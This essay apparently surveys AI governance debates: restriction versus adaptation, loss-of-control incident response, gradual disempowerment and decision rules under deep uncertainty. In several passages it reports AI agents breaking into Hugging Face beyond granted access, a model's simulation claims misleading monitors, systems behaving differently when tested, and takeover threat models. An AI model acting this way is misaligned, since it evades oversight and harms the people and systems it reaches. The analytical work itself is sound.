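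Better AI tools for finding software flaws would probably hurt organisations that don't install patches. Suppose a program has 100 exploitable flaws and an AI tool can find 90 of them. If the developer runs the tool and fixes all 90 before release, an attacker with the same tool will find little. Now suppose the program is already in use and the developer publishes the 90 fixes as a patch. A bank installs it and has 10 flaws left. A small clinic doesn't install it and still has all 100, and attackers can study the patch to learn where 90 of them are. The tool has made the bank safer but the clinic easier to attack. The example slightly understates the bank's risk, since AI agents vary from run to run and an attacker's copy may find flaws that the developer's missed.

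Defensive research can also help attackers directly. A tool that finds flaws for a developer finds them for an attacker too. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that trusted experts try to make dangerous compounds with the help of AI, to reveal gaps in the controls on materials, but a successful attempt would produce the instructions that a terrorist wants. Measuring a danger can also cause harm. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while the company was testing its models' hacking ability.

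These risks vary widely between projects. Backup copies of a hospital's records, stocks of masks and spare generators give an attacker almost nothing, so governments can pay for them openly and at once. Work that also produces a new method of attack needs secrecy, strong isolation and a plan to get the remedy to the people who need it before the method leaks.

### Why governments underinvest

Governments do not necessarily spend heavily on adaptation, even if it works. In climate policy, where the idea is well established, the OECD estimates that adaptation receives only 27% of total funding. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest two reasons why the United States has done so little to prepare for AI.

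Resilience requires many people to do their jobs well at the same time. Congress has to pass laws and provide money, agencies have to cooperate, and someone has to build warning systems and get information to thousands of local organisations. The federal government is bad at this after decades of adding procedures and opportunities to block decisions. Restricting AI companies is politically easier. A president can order it alone, and it feels fair because the burden falls on the firms that create the risk, whereas hospitals, utilities and taxpayers pay for resilience.

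This explanation is convincing, but it raises a problem for Kapoor and Narayanan's own proposal. They reject long-term nonproliferation partly because governments could not enforce it, yet the resilience they recommend requires competent work from far more people. If American government is as weak as they say, a realistic resilience programme would be late and incomplete. A fair comparison with nonproliferation would use realistic versions of both.

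Their best answer is that incomplete resilience still helps. If a programme meant for 1,000 hospitals reaches only 300, those 300 are safer. By contrast, if a government secures 99 of 100 copies of a dangerous model, the last copy can still supply the whole world. Much of the work on resilience can also go ahead without the US federal government. Toner lists state and local governments, companies and individuals among those who could act, and technology companies did much of the work against computer worms.

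But the 300 hospitals that act first will probably be those with the most money and staff, and attackers can turn to the other 700. The NCSC also expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from AI defences while poorer ones become more attractive targets. So the benefit would be smaller than we would expect from the number of protected hospitals, unless public money goes to the weakest hospitals first.

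The objection weakens Kapoor and Narayanan's timetable more than their aim. They think nonproliferation can delay the spread of a capability by at most a few months, and governments of the kind they describe will rarely finish a national programme in that time. For this reason they call resilience an urgent priority, and they accept some milder measures, such as testing models before release to give defenders more warning. Changing who pays for breaches might help more than urging people to act. The British government plans to consult in 2027 on who should be liable for cyber breaches, and a manufacturer that had to pay for the damage caused by its insecure products would have a reason to fix them even without an efficient government programme.

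## Irreversible harm and loss of control as limits to adaptation

A manufacturer that pays for breaches can improve its products because breaches are common and the company survives each one. Some harms from advanced AI may leave no opportunity to recover and try again.

### What learning from error requires

People can learn from an error only under four conditions:

1. Someone notices it.
2. Enough people and institutions survive it.
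3. Investigators trace it to its cause.
4. Someone corrects the cause before the error happens again.

In January 1954 a Comet, an early jet airliner, broke up over the Mediterranean and killed 35 people. Airlines grounded the aircraft but resumed flights in March, before anyone had found the cause, and in April a second Comet broke up and killed 21. Engineers then put a whole fuselage in a water tank, simulated the pressure changes of repeated flights, and found that metal fatigue was causing cracks. The crashes were irreversible for the people on board, but other people survived to build safer aircraft.

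Two hypothetical hazards each kill 10,000 people a year on average. The first is 1,000 accidents a year that kill ten people each. The second is a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a billion people. If investigators learn enough from the accidents to cut their number by 10% a year, about 350 accidents a year will remain after a decade, killing about 3,500 people.

Nobody can reduce the second hazard in this way, because it has a 99.9% chance of not happening in a given century, so there would almost certainly be no failures to investigate. People couldn't even tell how dangerous it was. If the true risk were 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times higher, they would still have a 90% chance of a century without a failure. Showing that the yearly risk was below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 years without one, by the same rule that gives an upper bound of 3/*n* after *n* clean tests.

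People can still prepare for the second hazard. If stocks of protective equipment halved the deaths, the average toll would fall to 5,000 a year. But a government would have to choose and pay for the equipment without ever seeing whether it worked in the disaster it was meant for. An ordinary epidemic could test some of the defences, though someone designing a pathogen might look for the gaps that remained.

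A disaster that killed a billion people would still leave about seven billion survivors, who could learn from it. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish such disasters from three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their future. They stress that evidence for severe harm is not evidence for a permanent outcome. People live in many places and some could adapt even after an extreme disaster, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain both why the disaster would happen and why recovery would fail. Anyone making the argument from ruin, in which small risks of permanent disaster add up, has to explain this too.

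Toner says her case for adaptation buffers does not cover AI takeover. Societies have often faced new technologies that gave criminals more powerful tools, and she considers the buffer a variation on how they usually cope. Societies have no experience with machines more capable than people, so she is "much less sanguine" that adapting over time would work in that case.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

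Misuse by people could also be too destructive for societies to learn by trial and error. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are technologies with mixed effects, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it. People haven't invented such a technology yet, but they couldn't uninvent it if they did.

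Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will eventually gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves his "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a destructive technology no matter what happened to them. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population.

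The main example in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" is a world in which anyone could release nuclear energy with glass, metal and a battery. Suppose a million people had the means to destroy a city, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance of at least one attempt would be about 63% a year. If the police stopped 99% of attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded within a century would still be about 63%. To cut that to 1%, they would have to stop 99.99%.

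For this reason the hypothesis seems to support almost total surveillance. Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, AI screens the recordings, and officials step in when someone appears to be preparing an attack. He also considers a form of global governance strong enough to restrain states. He says the hypothesis gives some reason to want stronger policing and global governance, though other reasons may outweigh it, and he acknowledges that such powers could serve a tyrant. He doesn't propose building the panopticon now.

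The most serious objection to a worldwide government that could watch everyone is that people might never be able to undo it if choosing it proved a mistake, because its opponents could not organise without its knowledge. Such a government could then be as permanent as the harm it was meant to prevent. Surveillance of the public also does little to restrain the officials who run it.

Another objection is that nobody knows whether there is a black ball in the urn. The fact that none has been drawn so far is weak evidence that there isn't one, because people who had drawn one might not have survived. A very dangerous technology may also require something scarce. Making a pathogen, for example, takes materials and laboratory skill, so governments can screen orders for DNA without watching everyone. The argument for total surveillance applies only if a capability requires nothing scarce and there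 is no adequate defence against it. Toner notes that some people in AI safety have argued for totalitarian surveillance, and advises those who want only a short delay in the spread of a capability to make clear that they aren't proposing this.

### Gradual disempowerment

Societies could also lose control without any attack or disaster. Jan Kulveit and colleagues make this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025):

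1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers, for example, and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for much of what people contribute.
3. Organisations that replace people with AI outcompete those that don't.
4. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, who have less power to make them change.

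They compare this to states that live on oil revenue, whose rulers depend less on taxpayers and so can afford to ignore them.

Adaptation can speed up the loss of human control. A hospital may automate its cyber defences because AI-assisted attacks move too fast for its staff, and then automate its scheduling to pay for the defences. Both decisions are sensible. But if an organisation each year hands over 20% of the decisions its staff still make, after ten years they will make only about 11% of the original decisions, even though no single year's change looks like giving up control.

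The third premise is open to dispute. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that a growing share of human work will consist of specifying what AI systems should do and overseeing them. They expect market forces to drive this shift, because poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to make business sense, and they want regulation to reinforce it.

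This is convincing for mistakes that cost the company money, but less so for a gradual loss of public influence, which may cost the company nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe a case in which markets and regulators did poorly. Critics blame social media algorithms for many social ills, but research on the harms remains contested, and regulators have been slow to act. After a car crash, by contrast, investigators can usually establish whether the car failed. Gradual disempowerment would probably resemble the social media case, so people might survive the error and still fail to identify its cause.

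### Telling adaptation from loss of control

According to Sienicki and Sienicki, delegating decisions to AI doesn't amount to disempowerment as long as people keep the effective right to decide, have something to replace the AI with, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A hospital could check whether it meets these conditions by running a ward without its AI scheduler for a day. It could also look at how often staff overrule the scheduler, because if nobody has done so for years, they may no longer be able to in practice.

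A society can lose the ability to stop using AI even if each of its organisations could still stop on its own. Suppose 100 hospitals in a region use AI for scheduling, and each would need 20 trained schedulers to replace it. If only 200 such people remain in the region, any one hospital could hire enough of them, but only ten could do so at once.

No single measurement would show when this happens. Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability-control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They warn that neither quantity has an agreed scale, and that a widening gap doesn't prove that control is inadequate, since safeguards may still be stronger than needed.

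The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, focuses on AI models that exceed their authorised limits. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes warning levels from 0, for normal operation, to 5, for a fundamental compromise of control mechanisms. In 2025 IST ran two exercises in which participants had to respond to a loss of control at an AI laboratory, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. IST's *An AI Loss of Control “Warning Shot”* (2026) predicts that control would probably disappear "gradually, and then suddenly".

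Such a scale could help a laboratory decide when to raise the alarm. It is less suited to gradual disempowerment, in which every model might stay within its authorised limits while people kept extending those limits.

People who willingly hand over a task can keep control of it if they could take it back when needed. Few people can navigate by the stars, but few would call that disempowerment. Satellite navigation doesn't decide where ships should go, and sailors could learn the old method again. This reasoning doesn't extend to tasks that nobody could take back in time, even if people gave them up willingly.

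Societies could also decide in advance what AI may not control. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with three of the writers of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. They agreed that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decision-making. A fixed limit is easier to check than a gradual trend. However, the three *AI 2027* writers add that handing over important decisions may make sense once someone has rigorously shown that the systems are safe, so the limit may move.

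### Managing a loss-of-control incident

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, considers what to do once control has failed. He adopts the second *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. He thinks people can manage the incident if regaining control is only extremely costly. No response plan can help if it is impossible, so governments have to prevent that situation.

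He also separates accidents from incidents in which an AI system works against human control. In an accident, systems may interact too fast for people to follow, so he recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt share trading or shut down a nuclear reactor. A system that resists control will adapt to the response. Officials would therefore have to escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they had verified that the threat was gone. He proposes three classes of response:

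| Class | If the system resists control | If the loss of control is accidental |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Operators isolate the system and monitor it more closely, at a single site at most | Automatic switches stop the system, or it waits for a person's approval |
| 1 | Governments shut down networks and data centres | Regulators order emergency shutdowns and split up national networks |
| 2 | Governments shut down critical infrastructure, including power, and accept catastrophic damage | Several countries shut systems down and disconnect their infrastructure from one another |

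IST reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face detected and contained the attack inside its own systems. Such a limited response would fall in Class 0. A Class 2 response could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people. Gruetzemacher would reserve a Class 2 response for cases where the AI system threatens to do more damage than the shutdown. Recovery could also be slow, because restoring networks before removing the AI system could bring the danger back.

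A society has to be able to survive its own emergency shutdown. Suppose an AI system would kill 100 million people if it were out of control, and a shutdown would certainly stop it. If the shutdown itself would kill a million people, it saves lives on average only when the chance that the system is out of control exceeds 1%. If stocks of food and backup power would reduce those deaths to 10,000, the threshold falls to 0.01%. Preparation also reduces the damage from false alarms, which would be more common if leaders acted on weaker evidence.

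Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order a shutdown if they know that people can survive it, which might deter an AI system from trying to take over. This deterrent works only on a system that weighs the risk of being shut down, so it doesn't prevent accidents. Gradual dependence on AI also weakens the plan. If AI runs food distribution and few people remember how to do it without AI, a shutdown will kill more people the later it happens.

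Gruetzemacher also wants to make recovery possible, though still difficult, after incidents that would otherwise be irreversible. His proposals rely on physical and mathematical limits that even a very intelligent system could not get around. Robots, for example, would stop working unless they regularly received a cryptographic code from equipment under human control, and power stations would keep a physical switch that nobody could bypass through a computer. An AI system might still persuade someone to issue the code or not to use the switch. Gruetzemacher accepts that such manipulation remains possible, but it is less certain to succeed than a technical attack.

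He calls such measures politically tractable compared with slowing down AI. That may be too optimistic, since he also says that no state has acted on research into feeding people after a catastrophe and that it is unclear who could manage the whole programme. His framework leaves out detection, but even a well-prepared response may fail if it starts too late. The framework also needs countries to cooperate, because an AI system running in several countries could survive a shutdown in one of them.

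Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, reject the idea that people could manage such an incident with a superintelligence. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) can be set out in four steps:

1. Developers train AI systems without being able to choose their goals precisely.
2. A superintelligence with different goals would have reason to take resources that people need and to stop them from interfering.
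3. It would be capable enough to succeed, and to avoid open conflict until it could.
4. The first serious failure would therefore also be the last.

They compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach if it fails in space. Tests on weaker AI systems would be like tests on the ground, because conditions change once a system can defeat its makers. They conclude that governments should stop the development of superintelligence worldwide.

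The first step fits what developers say about current training, but the third is much harder to support with evidence. People detected and stopped the incidents of 2026, which suggests that they can manage failures of current systems. A supporter of Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect this, since these systems are not superintelligent. If the third step is right, Gruetzemacher's response plan would be useless against a superintelligence, because the superintelligence would not reveal itself until it was too late for the plan to work. If the third step is wrong because even a superintelligence would depend on power stations and computers that people can switch off, preparation could save a great many lives. In either case, his plan would be useful against less capable systems.

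### Whether people could control superintelligent AI

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that "superintelligence" is a coherent idea, and prefer to discuss capability and power. They think growing capabilities may give AI systems more power, which may lead to a loss of control. People who fear superintelligence expect AI to gain power whatever anyone does, so they try to make it share human aims, which researchers call alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead stop AI from gaining that much power by giving each system only the access its task requires, making its actions reversible where possible, and having people monitor it.

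They also expect dangerous systems to fail early. A robot that broke traffic laws when asked to fetch paperclips quickly would never be put in charge of a factory, because organisations try out a system on less important work first.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* is a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. The group accepts that control is valuable while AI is close to human ability, because it gives people time to find better solutions, but expects control to fail against much more capable systems. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens that a good password protects people from ordinary criminals, but nothing will save them from Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency. The group argues that spy agencies don't rely on computer security alone, because they also have to make sure that their own staff aren't working for the enemy. It considers alignment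 more important than control because it is better not to have such a capable opponent at all.

Spy agencies also limit what even trusted employees can see, so the comparison supports control as well as alignment. It assumes that AI will become as formidable as Mossad, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially those working in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading others to act against their own interests. They think people are already close to the limit in both. The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit to be at the human level, and points out that human forecasting has improved greatly since the 1980s. AI systems now roughly match the best human forecasters on one benchmark, which is consistent with both positions. A clear and lasting AI lead over teams of people would be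 evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

The argument that dangerous systems fail early also assumes that an AI system gets access to important things only when someone grants it, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face took access nobody had given them. A system could also behave well in early tests because it recognised that it was being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor treat such deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can detect it by examining a system's internal workings and by using other AI. So far, these methods have caught some problems and missed others.

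The two sides also disagree about how to treat the uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could find out whether it is. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers briefly gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until further measurements ruled out the impact. By contrast, they think more observation is unlikely to settle the odds of nuclear war.

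The AI Futures Project says the distinction isn't clear, because forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the probability of a nuclear war before 2050 ranged from 16% to 40%. The project also points out that in early 2020 some people dismissed the danger of a Covid-19 pandemic because it depended on unproven assumptions. This is a good reason not to treat an uncertain risk as zero, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't propose to ignore the risk, and they want governments to fund research that would reduce the uncertainty. However, AI researchers may not know how long they have to do that research, whereas astronomers had years to measure the asteroid's path before its possible impact in 2032.

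Some policies would help in one future and do harm in the other. Narayanan and Kapoor favour publishing open-weight models and encouraging competition, because both prevent a few companies from gaining too much power. They admit that these policies could make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing them cautiously and being ready to change course. Governments could change their policy on competition, but nobody could recall the published models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation would also increase the danger of losing control, because it encourages a few developers to give their systems more autonomy and more access to data, which would make AI more powerful.

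The two sides agree on much more about current systems. They say in their joint statement that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and not give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also agree that AI able to learn, adapt and coordinate as well as the most capable people would not be a normal technology if it arrived within ten years. They still disagree about whether people could keep control of AI as it became increasingly superhuman.

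### Which harms leave room for trial and error

| Harm | Can people rely on trial and error? |
| --- | --- |
| AI-written phishing and fraud | Yes. There are many cases, and most victims can recover |
| Cyberattacks on single hospitals or companies | Mostly. Some people may die, but other organisations can learn from each attack |
| An engineered pandemic | No. The first one could kill millions, so defences have to be ready beforehand |
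| A permanent takeover by AI | No. Nobody would be able to correct the error |
| Loss of control over an AI system of roughly human ability | Disputed. People have stopped smaller incidents, but a response could come too late |
| Gradual disempowerment | Disputed. It would be slow, but people might not recognise it or be able to reverse it |

People who disagree about how likely a harm is can still agree to act before the first case. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI adds much to the danger of bioterrorism, but they still want governments to control the materials needed for it. There is no such agreement about AI takeover, because the measures that might prevent it, such as a worldwide halt, would sacrifice a great deal needlessly if the danger were not real.

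For the two disputed harms, much depends on whether people could still switch the systems off and live without them. Engineers can test part of this now by disconnecting AI from a hospital or a section of the power grid for a day, but that wouldn't show whether a system much more capable than any existing one would prevent the disconnection.

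## Choosing a mix of restriction and adaptation under deep uncertainty

Governments have to decide how far to restrict AI before anyone can show whether people could keep control of it. Analysts call this deep uncertainty, meaning that people cannot agree on what might happen, how likely it is or how bad it would be. Reasonable decision rules can favour different policies even when applied to the same figures, so the choice of policy depends partly on the rule.

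### Three decision rules

The losses in this table are invented for illustration. They include the damage AI does and the benefits people give up. In the mild future, AI causes harm that societies can mostly repair, and in the severe future it makes a catastrophe possible. Restriction leads to larger losses in the mild future because people could have safely enjoyed more of the benefits they gave up.

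| Policy | Loss in mild future | Loss in severe future | Worst loss | Greatest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restriction | 40 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Adaptation | 10 | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Mix | 20 | 45 | 45 | 15 |

A government that wants to minimise its worst possible loss (the maximin rule applied to losses) chooses restriction, under which it never loses more than 40.

A policy's regret in a given future is its loss minus the smallest loss that any policy on the list would have in that future. In the mild future, adaptation is best, with a loss of 10, and restriction has a regret of 30. In the severe future, restriction is best, the mix has a regret of 15, and adaptation has a regret of 70. A government that minimises its largest possible regret therefore chooses the mix.

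The third rule is to minimise expected loss, which requires a probability *p* for the severe future:

- Restriction: 40 − 10*p*
- Adaptation: 10 + 90*p*
- Mix: 20 + 25*p*

Adaptation has the lowest expected loss if *p* is below about 15%, the mix does from there up to about 57%, and restriction does above that. Two officials who put the chance of a severe future at 20% and 50% would therefore both choose the mix, without needing to settle their disagreement.

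In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such probabilities at all. A sound estimate needs either a record of similar events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker, and they argue that we have neither for AI catastrophe. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) accepts that experts' figures are often best guesses, but proposes other ways to express uncertainty.

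One of them replaces a single probability with a range. CSET, the think tank that published Lohn's paper, illustrates this with a die. Suppose people know that one side shows a star and two sides don't, but know nothing about the other three. Their "belief" in a star is 1/6, which is what the evidence supports, and its "plausibility" is 4/6, which is what the evidence hasn't ruled out. If the probability of the severe future had the same range, from 17% to 67%, adaptation alone would never have the lowest expected loss, but the evidence would not settle the choice between the mix and restriction.

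Minimising regret avoids probabilities, but it has the odd weakness that adding an option the government would reject can change its choice among the others. Suppose someone adds a worldwide halt to the list, with a loss of 70 in the mild future and 5 in the severe one. The halt's greatest regret is 60, so the government would still reject it under this rule. But the smallest loss in the severe future falls from 30 to 5, which raises the mix's greatest regret to 40, while restriction's stays at 30. The government would therefore switch from the mix to restriction.

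### What the table hides

The table gives the mix losses of 20 in the mild future and 45 in the severe one. These are lower than the averages of the losses from restriction and adaptation, 25 and 65, which might be expected of a policy halfway between them. The table's figures are therefore based on the assumption that the two approaches strengthen each other, and the case for the mix depends on it. If the mix had the average losses instead, its greatest regret would be 35, worse than restriction's, and no value of *p* would make its expected loss lower than that of both other policies.

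There is some evidence that restriction and adaptation help each other. Delaying a model's release lengthens the adaptation buffer, which gives hospitals more time to protect themselves. But restrictions can also hinder adaptation, as Hugging Face found when commercial models' safeguards blocked its investigators. A good mix therefore needs restrictions that give defenders time or access. Restriction and adaptation policies chosen separately may not do this, even if each is sensible.

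People also disagree about the losses. If adaptation lost 60 in the severe future instead of 100, it would have the lowest expected loss as long as the probability of that future was no more than 40%. If it lost 1,000, the probability would have to be below about 1%. People who agree on the odds could still choose opposite policies because they disagree about how much damage a society could repair.

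A table with two futures also leaves out anything nobody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that analysts can't list all the relevant events for frontier AI, let alone give them probabilities. It recommends that they systematically invent plausible catastrophes, then estimate the probability and losses of each. This would lengthen the list, but analysts still couldn't know whether it was complete.

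### Testing a plan against many futures

In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND described a method now known as robust decision making. Analysts usually predict the most likely future and look for the best policy for it. In robust decision making, they start with a proposed policy, use a computer to test it in many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They then revise the policy to handle those conditions and test it again. The aim is a policy that does acceptably well in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

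A small example can be worked out by hand. Suppose a frontier model will be able to break into hospital networks three months from now. Nobody knows whether open-weight models will catch up 2, 5, 8 or 11 months after that, or whether hospitals need 6, 12, 18 or 24 months to prepare. Together, these possibilities make 16 futures.

| Policy | Futures in which hospitals are ready in time |
| --- | --- |
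| No new policy | 4 of 16 |
| Developers delay open release by five months | 8 of 16 |
| Hospitals prepare in half the time | 10 of 16 |
| Both | 15 of 16 |

The combined policy fails only if open-weight models catch up in two months and hospitals would originally have needed 24 months. This result shows planners which facts matter most to their decision, and they can look for a remedy for that case, such as disconnecting the machines that hospitals can't protect in time. It doesn't mean that the policy has a 15 in 16 chance of success, because nobody has shown that the futures are equally likely.

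RAND's more recent case for resilience uses similar reasoning, but it compares resilience only with doing nothing and with waiting to see what happens, which are both weak alternatives. In the example, combining a delay with faster preparation does much better than preparation alone.

### Changing course as evidence arrives

Some plans work better if they change as people learn more. In a 2013 paper, Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed a method for making such plans, dynamic adaptive policy pathways, and applied it to water management in the Netherlands. For example, a higher dike may protect a town only until the sea rises by a certain amount. Planners work out in advance which measures could follow one another. They also choose signposts (facts to monitor) and triggers (the values at which they will change the policy).

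*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that AI policymakers borrow from this kind of environmental management. It adds that they need up-to-date information about AI systems and must be ready for abrupt changes in how the systems perform.

Suppose a government wants to protect hospitals from AI-assisted attacks. Outside testers regularly measure what share of attacks on a simulated hospital network the best AI model can complete. The government decides that a model that can complete 40% would put hospitals in serious danger, and emergency protection takes eight months to install. If the success rate doubles every four months, the government has to start installing the protection by the time the rate reaches 10%, because two doublings will take it to 40% in eight months.

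| Signpost | Trigger | Policy from then on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Start of the plan | Companies report incidents and admit outside testers, and hospitals keep offline copies of their records |
| Success rate of the best model | 10% | Developers give defenders early access and delay publishing the weights, and the government pays for emergency protection |
| Hospitals' results in surprise exercises | 90% restore their main services within a day | The delay ends, and developers may publish |
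| Success rate of the best open-weight model | 10%, before hospitals are ready | The delay ends because it no longer helps, and hospitals disconnect machines they can't protect |

After the delay begins, the plan follows one of two routes, depending on whether hospitals are ready before an open-weight model catches up. Delaying publication keeps both routes open, whereas publishing the weights at the start would rule out a delay. The plan also states when the restriction ends, as Kapoor and Narayanan ask of anyone who proposes a restriction.

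The trigger depends heavily on the forecast. If the success rate doubles every two months, it will rise from 10% to 40% in four months, with the emergency protection only half finished. A trigger of 2.5% would leave enough time, but it would also make the government more likely to pay for protection against a capability that then stops improving. Arranging contracts and staff in advance could shorten the eight months without that drawback.

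### Whether anyone can trust the triggers

A trigger can fire late if the measurement behind it is inaccurate. If testers use a poor harness that halves the model's score, they will report 10% when the true rate is already 20%, leaving four months to prepare instead of eight. A new model could also pass the trigger and the danger level at the same time if it improved on its predecessor as much as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3. A plan's initial measures therefore have to be strong enough to reduce the damage even if no warning comes.

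*The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026) cites research showing that even sophisticated capability tests miss real-world risks when conditions change quickly or attackers are involved. It recommends also measuring AI's effects on society. The number of successful attacks on hospitals, for instance, doesn't depend on whether a model recognises a test. But such measures rise only after people have been harmed, so they are a reasonable trigger for action against fraud but a very poor one for action against an engineered pandemic.

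The paper also recommends that developers explain publicly how they will act on a warning, because doubts about what others will do can stop everyone from acting. Suppose a pause works only if four companies all join. If one company thinks each of its three rivals has an 80% chance of pausing, independently of the others, it should expect only a 51% chance that all three will pause. If clear public commitments raise each rival's chance to 95%, the chance that all three will pause rises to 86%.

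Companies can also revise their commitments. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) lists leading developers' policies for handling dangerous capabilities. By May, Anthropic's policy had reached version 3.2, Google DeepMind's version 3.1 and OpenAI's version 2. A trigger based on an outdated test should change, but a company can also weaken a trigger just as its next model approaches it.

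A law could require companies to announce a policy revision months ahead, publish their reasons and get an outside body's approval. But governments change their plans too, as the EU did when it postponed its rules for high-risk AI. A pathway is safer if part of it doesn't depend on anyone keeping a promise. For example, a hospital that has offline copies of its records and staff who can use them still has both if a company changes its policy.

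The Federation of American Scientists, a think tank in Washington, warns against "dashboard theater", in which officials monitor many indicators without tying them to any action. A government can avoid this by specifying in advance who must act when an indicator reaches its trigger level and which funds they will use.

### Measures that most views support

*Converging Risks* sorts opinions about AI into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped, the "normal technology" camp expects it to spread gradually like electricity, and the "autonomous power" camp thinks it may escape human control. The Federation of American Scientists finds that all three could support better testing, more openness from developers and more technical expertise in government.

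People who disagree about the future of AI can vote for the same law for different reasons. Someone in the mirage camp wants outside testing because it exposes products that don't work, while someone who fears loss of control wants it because it might reveal a model that evades supervision. Each finds incident reports useful for the same reason they want testing.

Stronger infrastructure has even broader appeal, because backup systems, separated networks and recovery plans protect a hospital from ordinary criminals as well as from AI-assisted ones. Narayanan and Kapoor use the term "no regret" policies for measures that help whatever happens, such as early-warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers. The term is slightly too generous, because these measures cost money and so carry a small regret in the sense used in the decision table.

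Staged release has somewhat narrower support. The Federation of American Scientists wants developers to consider giving vetted defenders and operators of critical infrastructure early access to models that could help attackers. It admits that such restrictions can delay beneficial uses, and proposes regularly reviewing when to lift them. Someone must also decide who counts as a trusted defender. A large bank would probably qualify easily, while a village clinic, which needs more help, might not.

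### Open weights, money and political attention

Compromise is much harder over open-weight models. Publishing them helps if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control, so Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise policy is unlikely to work.

They suggest that governments should try to avoid restrictions on freedom that people with different values could reasonably reject. This is a good test for measures whose benefits are speculative, but it is harder to apply here because someone living near a biological laboratory could also reasonably reject the risk that a published model imposes on her. People could reasonably object to either restricting or allowing publication, so a government has to judge which objection is stronger for a particular capability.

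Restriction and adaptation also compete for money and staff. A specialist who spends the year inspecting chip exports can't spend it testing hospital networks. But the way resources are divided can change from year to year, whereas nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published.

Political attention is also limited, and a failed attempt at restriction can use up goodwill. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that sceptics of catastrophic AI risk became an organised camp in 2024, especially during the debate over a Californian AI safety bill. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their interests, and others were scholars who thought the government was overstepping its authority. Proposing broadly supported measures separately from disputed ones would keep an argument over open weights from delaying hospital backups.

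### Layered defence

A mix of measures also provides layered defence, because one safeguard can catch what another misses. In the psychologist James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model, each safeguard has weaknesses, like the holes in a slice of cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

Suppose an attack has to get past three layers of defense: a model's safeguards, a monitoring system and a hospital's own security. Each layer fails to stop 10% of attacks. If the failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks get through all three. Now suppose half of each layer's failures come from a single weakness that all three share. Each layer still fails 10% of the time, but about 5% of attacks get through, about 50 times as many.

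Another layer with the same weakness would barely help, even if it were otherwise excellent. A layer that stopped only half of all attacks, whether or not they exploited that weakness, would cut the share that gets through from 5% to 2.5%. Planners should therefore consider how a new safeguard could fail, as well as how often.

Developers increasingly use AI models to supervise other AI models, which can easily create shared weaknesses because both may make the same mistake. For example, Mythos 5 repeatedly claimed to be in a simulation, and those claims would have misled Anthropic's newer monitors. Offline records and spare generators are valuable partly because they work without an AI model's judgement.

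Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nonproliferation also creates shared weaknesses, because it makes many products depend on the same few models. They compare this to the 2000s, when computer worms spread widely because so many machines ran Microsoft Windows. More models would help only if they were different enough not to share flaws, since a hundred products built on one open-weight model could all inherit the same flaw.

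### The comparison with climate policy

Bernardi and colleagues' comparison with climate policy is useful because in both cases neither restriction nor adaptation is enough alone. Restricting new AI models doesn't recall the ones people have already downloaded, just as cutting emissions doesn't remove the carbon dioxide already in the air.

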